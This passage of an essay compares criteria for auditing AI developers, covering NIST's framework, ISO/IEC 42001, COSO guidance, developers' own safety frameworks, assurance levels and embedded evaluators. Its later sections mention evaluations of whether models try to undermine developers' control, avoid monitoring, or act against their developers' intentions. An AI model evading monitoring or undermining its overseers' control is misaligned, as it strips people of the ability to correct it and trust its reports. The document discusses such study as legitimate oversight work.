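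Attestation still needs criteria, and European regulators have found these hard to supply. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the large accounting firms could assess procedures, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but struggled to judge how the platform's algorithms behaved. There were hardly any criteria for that, so each firm had to develop its own.

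Brown's company, BABL AI, audits AI systems and lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, so Brown's praise for that standard carries somewhat less weight. Brown's account of the missing criteria is more persuasive because it describes a problem with audits that Brown otherwise considers a success.

### COSO's guidance for companies that use AI

COSO released its guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the seventeen principles to eight kinds of use:

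- extracting data from documents
- cleaning and combining data
- processing and reconciling transactions
- carrying out tasks with several steps
- forecasting and drafting analyses
- monitoring for anomalies
- summarising information
- working with people through a chat interface

Suppose the bicycle manufacturer starts using generative AI to match invoices to purchase orders. Under COSO's reading of Principle 3, the tool needs a named owner with the authority to change it. COSO warns that such tools can be "confidently wrong", so staff should treat each match as a claim to validate. A vendor may update the model without much notice, so one test is not enough. Deloitte suggests tracking figures such as how often staff override the tool. If clerks overrode 2 percent of its matches in March and 9 percent in April, someone should find out why.

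This would help the company's finance director with her Section 404 assessment, but it would do little for someone auditing the developer that built the model, because COSO wrote the guidance for organisations that use AI. The risks it lists are unreliable data and output, opaque reasoning, security and privacy, bias, dependence on vendors, and weak governance. It does not list the risk that a model helps a terrorist or escapes its developer's control, so a developer that followed the guidance in its own accounting would still not know whether its next model is safe to release.

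One of the five authors works at Meta, which develops such models, and another works at Ernst & Young. COSO's usual readers are managers, finance staff and auditors, so there is no need to suspect that the authors avoided the subject.

A developer could instead apply COSO's seventeen principles to an objective of its own, such as ensuring that no model it releases will seriously help anyone make a biological weapon. Some of the principles would work well. Under Principle 5, on accountability, an assessor would ask whether managers earn bonuses for releasing models on time. Under Principle 9, on significant change, she would ask whether anyone reassessed the risks after the model improved sharply at biology. She would then have to decide whether a shortcoming "severely reduces" the chance of meeting the objective. Materiality helps with that decision in an audit of financial controls, but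 COSO offers no equivalent for weapons.

### The three texts against the four attributes

| Attribute | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | COSO's AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free from bias | Good: a public agency wrote it after workshops and public comment, though the White House can order changes | Fairly good: international bodies work by consensus, but the organisation proposes what the certificate will cover | Mixed: COSO commissioned it from five authors, including staff of an audit firm and an AI developer |
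| Reasonably consistent measurement | Poor: it sets no risk tolerance, and organisations choose which outcomes to apply | Good on whether a process exists, weaker on whether the process is adequate | Fair for routine uses, where it suggests minimum controls and metrics |
| Complete | Broad on kinds of harm, thin on catastrophe | Covers management of AI, not how a model behaves | Omits severe risks from building AI |
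| Relevant to a developer's safety work | Partly: it covers developers as well as users | Partly: good management helps but does not make a model safe | Hardly: it concerns the use of AI |

NIST's framework has the best claim to due process. NIST took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, held three workshops, and posted the comments online.

An American accountant could presume that NIST's framework is suitable because it went through due process. Yet NIST reports a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk, and warns that people can game or oversimplify measurements. Even with the presumption, the accountant should refuse the engagement if she finds the framework too vague.

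### One release and two auditors

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and hires two auditors, who work separately, to report on whether it meets NIST's Measure 2.6. Under this outcome, the developer demonstrates that the system is safe, that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. Each auditor could turn that into four tests:

1. Obtain the written risk tolerance and check who approved it and when.
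2. Check that the developer tested for every risk it had identified.
3. Examine the test results and repeat a sample of the tests.
4. Compare the results with the tolerance.

The auditors should agree about the first two tests. They will have trouble agreeing about the fourth if the tolerance is that the model must give "no significant help" to a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

The developer ran a trial in which 60 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task resembling part of the work. Of the 30 who used the model, 12 succeeded (40 percent), compared with 8 of the 30 who had only a search engine (27 percent). With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 10-point fall in the success rate to a 37-point rise (95 percent confidence interval).

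The first auditor passes the model because the difference is not statistically significant. The second fails it because a trial that can't rule out a 37-point rise has not demonstrated safety. The second auditor reads NIST's text more accurately, since it puts the burden of demonstrating safety on the developer. But the first can reasonably defend the pass by citing the word "significant" in the developer's own tolerance.

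The two auditors would agree if the developer had set a numerical limit for the top of the confidence interval. Both would fail the model if the limit were 10 points and pass it if the limit were 40. But NIST asks only that the tolerance be reasonable, so an auditor who thought 40 points far too high would have to argue about what "reasonable" means.

The two auditors can also get different results on the third test by chance. Suppose the model's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts to get around them, and each auditor makes 500 attempts. Each has a 61 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.999⁵⁰⁰), so there is a 48 percent chance that one auditor finds a failure and the other doesn't. With 3,000 attempts each, that chance falls to about 9 percent. Brown says the profession has not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

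ISO/IEC 42001 would probably produce more agreement between two auditors. It requires a process for managing AI risks, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines suggest how to test something similar. An auditor would list the developer's models, compare the list with the training logs to make sure none is missing, and choose a sample. For each model in the sample, she would check that someone with the right authority approved a risk assessment before release. If an assessment is dated two days after the release, both auditors should notice.

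The two auditors might still disagree about whether an assessment was any good. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a University of Oxford comparison (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), describes separate ISO and IEC guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894. Under this guidance, an organisation setting its risk criteria should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent, and allow for several risks at once. If our developer has done all this and rated the pathogen risk "low", one auditor may accept the rating while the other may ask for better evidence.

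Both would more likely conclude that the developer's process conforms. But they would be agreeing on an easier question, because the developer could keep its certificate and still release the model they disagreed about under NIST's framework.

### A prototype for outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University say in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are mainly for organisations to use internally. They built a prototype assessment for outsiders to use. An assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people a system affects, collects documents, code and data, and grades each stage of the work from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), with separate grades for the process and its results. The assessor then gives the whole system one of four ratings. One of these is that the assessor did not have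 enough access to evaluate the system, which would be valuable for the public to know about an AI developer.

The grades are more specific than NIST's outcomes, but assessors could still disagree about them. One row concerns whether a team understood how its system would fit into the organisation's existing work. For both a 3 and a 4, the team has considered this and obtained approval. The main difference is that a 3 leaves "some room for improvement", which two assessors could easily judge differently.

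Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. They interviewed four people at a private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned, and seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed faults that a check of the paperwork could easily miss. One employee said the firm had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI.

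The trials were less informative about measurement. The researchers did not collect the systems' data or performance results, so they hardly tested the half of the grading that concerns results. They also do not report having separate assessors grade the same system.

They also interviewed six experts, most of whom found the prototype sound. Three thought errors could arise, for example because assessors might judge inconsistently. One repeatedly called the prototype too high-level, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, the kind that matters most for severe risks. The experts had seen only a ten-minute presentation, so their opinions are weak evidence. NIST helped fund the research, as did PricewaterhouseCoopers, which wrote the COSO framework and could sell this sort of assurance.

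### A process without a limit on risk

The best argument for the general standards is that people already know them. Kim and colleagues cite research showing AI auditors are beginning to converge on NIST's framework and the EU's AI law, though they consider both quite broad. Auditors have experience checking policies, approvals and records. Bad management can also make a dangerous model more likely. If nobody at a developer has the authority to delay a release, an auditor should report that, even if she can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

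Ziosi and colleagues add that risk management standards contain useful practices that high-stakes industries have tested for decades. An organisation has to justify its risk criteria, look for risks systematically instead of starting from a fixed list, and check whether its safeguards work. Their comparison covers ISO's general risk standard, ISO/IEC 23894 and a standard for medical devices, among others, but does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail.

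The researchers also found that these standards are often abstract and were not written with the most advanced AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is slow when developers release new models every few months. The standards also start from a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The standards rarely provide for stress-testing by outsiders. More detailed standards describe techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces how smaller failures could combine into a large one, but researchers have done little to find out whether these techniques work for advanced AI.

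The most serious objection is that none of the three texts sets a limit on severe risk. An organisation can identify a risk, assess it, document it, have a senior manager accept it, and satisfy most of the requirements, however severe the risk is. By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues report that aviation regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

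Copying that approach for AI would be difficult. Engineers can estimate a very small risk of a crash partly because they know how often individual parts fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model's help leads to a biological attack, so a limit of one in a billion would be almost impossible to check. A limit on something testable, such as the results of a trial with novices, would be more practical, but somebody would still have to show that the trial predicts real harm.

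The general standards would be much more useful with such a limit. Section 404 already pairs COSO's broad framework with the SEC's definition of a material weakness. NIST's framework allows the same arrangement, because it recognises that policymakers can influence an organisation's risk tolerance. If a regulator set the limit at 10 points, a developer could no longer pass by setting its own limit at 40. Until a regulator sets a limit, the closest equivalents are the capabilities that developers' own safety frameworks say should trigger stronger safeguards.

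## Whether AI developers' own safety frameworks could serve as the criteria

An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A typical one lists dangerous capabilities, such as expertise in biological weapons, and describes the safeguards the developer will add if a model acquires them. An auditor could use that policy as the criteria and report on whether the developer followed it. This would avoid one weakness of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which cover AI management in general and include little about severe risks. But the developer would be audited against criteria it wrote itself.

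### The case for checking a developer against its own policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) argues for auditing developers against their own frameworks, and calls these audits compliance reviews. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, so a reviewer could start without waiting for someone to write a standard. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and each describes what its company intends to do. Anyone can read them, which meets AT Section 101's requirement that users have access to the criteria.

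At present, only the staff who carry out a framework can easily tell whether the company follows it. Customers, governments and often the company's own directors can't. Whether the company follows its framework also matters to rival developers, because some define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Evidence that a rival keeps its promises might make them less inclined to rush. Homewood and colleagues also cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

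A compliance review does not assess whether the policy is adequate. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model's skill at cyberattacks, and to withhold the model only if it could shut down a national power grid unaided. If the reviewer confirms that the developer ran the tests and that the model fell short of that limit, the developer passes, even if the model could shut down a hospital. Homewood and colleagues leave the framework's adequacy to a separate review. Anthropic made the same distinction in its May 2025 framework. It committed to roughly annual outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

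The reviewer also has to turn general promises into things she can check. She could grade each promise as it stands, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation, or she could grade the maturity of the company's processes on a five-level scale. Alternatively, the company could break each promise into controls before the review. In one of Homewood and colleagues' examples, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough) accurate after release. Five controls support it, including two named staff who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of likely threats. The reviewer marks each control in a random sample "yes" or "no".

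Two reviewers should usually agree about those marks. But all five controls could exist while the safety case was wrong, a problem much like the one Leitch described in COSO's control matrices. The company, or a firm it hires, would also write the controls and might well keep them confidential. The controls would then be the real criteria, and under AT 101 a practitioner must restrict her report to readers who have access to the criteria.

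### A test the developer chooses, words and can revise

A developer's safety framework would fail the SEC's test for Section 404 criteria because it did not go through due process. It could pass AT 101's test only if it were free from bias, measurable, complete and relevant.

A developer's own framework may be biased, since the developer decides which risks to include. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined cover two to four kinds of risk, and most don't explain why they leave out the others. The choice of risks also affects completeness, because an auditor who checks only compliance cannot fault a developer for ignoring a risk that its framework omits.

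The developer can also change the policy. One version of Google DeepMind's framework described a dangerous level of AI research ability as "substantially accelerating" progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates". Suppose a new model speeds up research to 2.3 times the 2020 to 2024 rate. Two auditors would probably agree that it had reached the dangerous level under the old wording, but to apply the new wording they would first have to agree on which years set the historical rate. xAI replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them.

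Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that a company can loosen its public wording without changing what its staff do. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why. An explanation helps readers judge the change, but an auditor using the new version would still have no breach to report if Anthropic didn't pause.

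A developer can revise its safety framework alone, even in the week before a release that the old version would have blocked. COSO can also revise its criteria, but its 2013 revision took more than two years, included public comment, and applied to every company that used the framework. An auditor could reduce the problem of developers changing their own criteria by assessing the developer against the version in force at the start of the year and listing every later change in the audit report.

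### A six-month deadline and an "appropriate" standard

An auditor can test only some of the promises in developers' frameworks. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. xAI stated that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details.

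Suppose two auditors check a developer that has made both commitments. Its records show that it tested a model on 5 January and not again until 28 August, so both auditors report that it missed the six-month deadline. They disagree about its security, although neither has misread the framework. Both find that sixty employees can copy the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run it. One auditor compares this with normal practice at software companies and calls it appropriate. The other considers the threat from foreign intelligence services and calls it inappropriate.

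| Attribute | Re-evaluate at least every six months | "Appropriate" security standards |
|---|---|---|
| Free from bias | Doubtful: the developer picked the interval, perhaps one it already met | Poor: the developer can call whatever it does appropriate |
| Reasonably consistent measurement | Good on dates, weaker on whether a quick rerun of a few tests counts | Poor: auditors have to supply their own standard |
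| Complete | No: it leaves out what the developer must do about a bad result | No: it names neither the threats nor the protections |
| Relevant | Yes: a model can become more dangerous after release | Yes: a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards |

An auditor could reasonably report on whether the developer met the deadline, if she made clear how little the deadline covers. She should decline to give an opinion on "appropriate" security until the developer replaces the word with a specific requirement, such as limiting access to the weights to twenty named employees and checking the list monthly.

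But a more precise promise isn't always more demanding. If a developer promised to re-evaluate its models every five years, auditors would agree on whether it had. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to do so every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. An auditor who knew only Microsoft's promise would have no reason to think its six-month interval was long. She would learn this by comparing the two companies' frameworks, which a review of one company against its own policy doesn't require.

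### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues made that comparison for the twelve companies. They work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI developers' risk management, and took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher first scored three of the categories and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent, on which firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

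Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18. Companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. None reached 25 percent for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

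The researchers also combined the highest scores that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. This suggests that many companies could make stronger promises now, since a competitor has already made them. These practices could also be a starting point for common criteria that no single developer controls, although promises that suit one company may not suit another.

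SaferAI's scores are weighted, show where each company is weak, and do not end in a single verdict of "effective". Leech and Gupta wanted something similar for internal control in 2005. SaferAI also publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the reason for it.

The order at the top depends on how the categories are weighted. If governance counted half as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead with about 33 percent to Anthropic's 32. Some of the scoring levels are also hard to tell apart, such as "partially addressed," which earns 25 percent, and "moderately addressed," which earns 50. The researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably made the results fairer, but they do not report how closely two people scoring separately would have agreed. SaferAI also disclosed that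 it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

More importantly, the scores measure only what companies wrote, so a developer could earn 100 percent while ignoring its own policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published report, despite having committed to share evaluation results. They also checked whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a danger threshold that was far too high. Their study complements a compliance review, which checks whether a company keeps its promises. Even with both, someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards work.

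### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They object to auditing only a company's best-known product, because an unreleased model that staff use internally may be more dangerous. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

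| Level | Duration | What the auditor relies on | When the paper expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Her own tests of one system, some internal documents, and the company's word for much of the rest | Already, in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access, internal records, interviews across departments, and repeats of some company tests | Early to mid-2026 |
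| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model and authority to examine anything of concern | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at level 1 might report that she spent three weeks testing a system and found no sign that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She could easily miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and she probably wouldn't notice if the company hid something. At level 4, the auditor assumes the company may be lying and designs her checks accordingly.

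The levels would help readers considerably, since "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from two weeks of testing to years of inspection. But they describe the strength of the evidence, and stronger evidence does not make a vague criterion more precise. An auditor at level 4 could establish exactly who has access to a model's weights and still not know whether that access is "appropriate".

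Brundage and colleagues want every audit to apply criteria set in advance, drawn from regulations, international standards, industry practice, companies' own commitments and expert advice. They concede that no generally accepted set is detailed enough yet. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and tests for success. This would take the choice away from the developer, whereas Section 404 leaves it with management. It could also lead each audit firm to apply a different standard, which companies complained about in 2005.

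The paper mainly proposes an overseer modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke auditors' credentials and whose standards would need government approval. In the meantime, it recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality, including how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Nobody gathered that information before the SEC accepted COSO's framework. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell or perform these audits, so they stand to gain if the market grows, although published agreement rates could embarrass auditors as easily as help them.

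### What the law supplies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. This makes the developer's promises legally binding, but Stelling and colleagues report that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a developer that promises tests every six months can be fined for a late one, while a promise to test "as appropriate" carries very little risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their own safety protocols.

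The European Union does more to supply criteria from outside the company. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which sets out what their frameworks must contain. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must also make someone responsible for assessing whether the company's risk processes are adequate and reporting the results to the board or a similar body. This covers adequacy as well as compliance. However, the code lets the company choose who does the assessment, including its own staff.

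Congress is considering stronger measures, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Officials who can block a model need some test of what is too dangerous, so these bills would probably lead to written criteria eventually. Auditors could then use those criteria as they now use the SEC's definition of a material weakness.

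### What the assessors inside the companies report against

Outside assessors have already started work without settled criteria. In September 2026, leading developers promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive such access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

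METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. This is a useful research question, but not one the company can pass or fail. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

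METR's earlier work came closer to an attestation. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that included an argument about the danger of its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section, publishing its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. As under Section 404, management made a claim and an outsider examined it. But no outside standard defined how strong the argument had to be, so METR relied on its own judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. Examining the same risk at all four makes the companies easier to compare than four reviews against four different policies would.

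OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors of the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. The team will ask, for example, whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

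These subjects are all worthwhile, but naming them does not provide criteria for judging them. If Transluce reports that OpenAI's tests for deception are poor, OpenAI could reply that they are as good as anyone's, and neither could point to an agreed standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic does expect them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which would be a compliance review. As recently as December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks.

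Most of the argument about these arrangements has concerned access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he considers the four assessors credible. An auditor can't judge records she never sees, but two assessors with unlimited access could still disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

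Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. How well this works depends on how the claims are worded. If a developer claims that "our models rarely try to avoid monitoring", an evaluator has to decide what "rarely" means. Two evaluators could both check the claim that "our models tried to avoid monitoring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal tasks last quarter" by counting attempts, provided the developer also defines an attempt. The developer would still choose which claims to make and could leave out its worst results.

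### A Section 404 for AI

A yearly report would make that kind of silence harder. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency, includes a suggestion, drawn from public comments, that public companies working on AI assess each year whether their internal controls over AI risk management, documentation and disclosure are effective, and that auditors attest to the assessment. NTIA compares this directly with what public companies do for financial reporting. It also quotes a comment from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which would probably compete for the new audits, calling the financial reporting system the "gold standard".

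Like Section 404 in 2002, the suggestion requires a verdict of "effective" without supplying criteria. It also wouldn't cover developers that aren't public companies, however dangerous their models.

A developer's safety framework could fill part of the gap. Suppose an auditor finds that thirty-four of a framework's forty commitments are clear enough to test, while the other six depend on words such as "appropriate". The developer kept all but one of the thirty-four. The auditor could give an opinion on those thirty-four, describe the failure, and list the six on which she could not give an opinion. Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest that reviewers highlight commitments that need more detail. Publishing the list every year would give the developer some reason to shorten it, though it could do so by deleting the vague commitments rather than clarifying them.

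She would also need a rule for deciding how much the one failure matters. Re-evaluating a model five days late is a small lapse, while releasing one without testing its knowledge of biological weapons could be a disaster, yet each counts as one broken commitment out of thirty-four. Auditors of financial reporting use the definition of a material weakness to make this judgment. A developer could write a similar definition into its own framework, but it would then decide which of its own failures the public should worry about.
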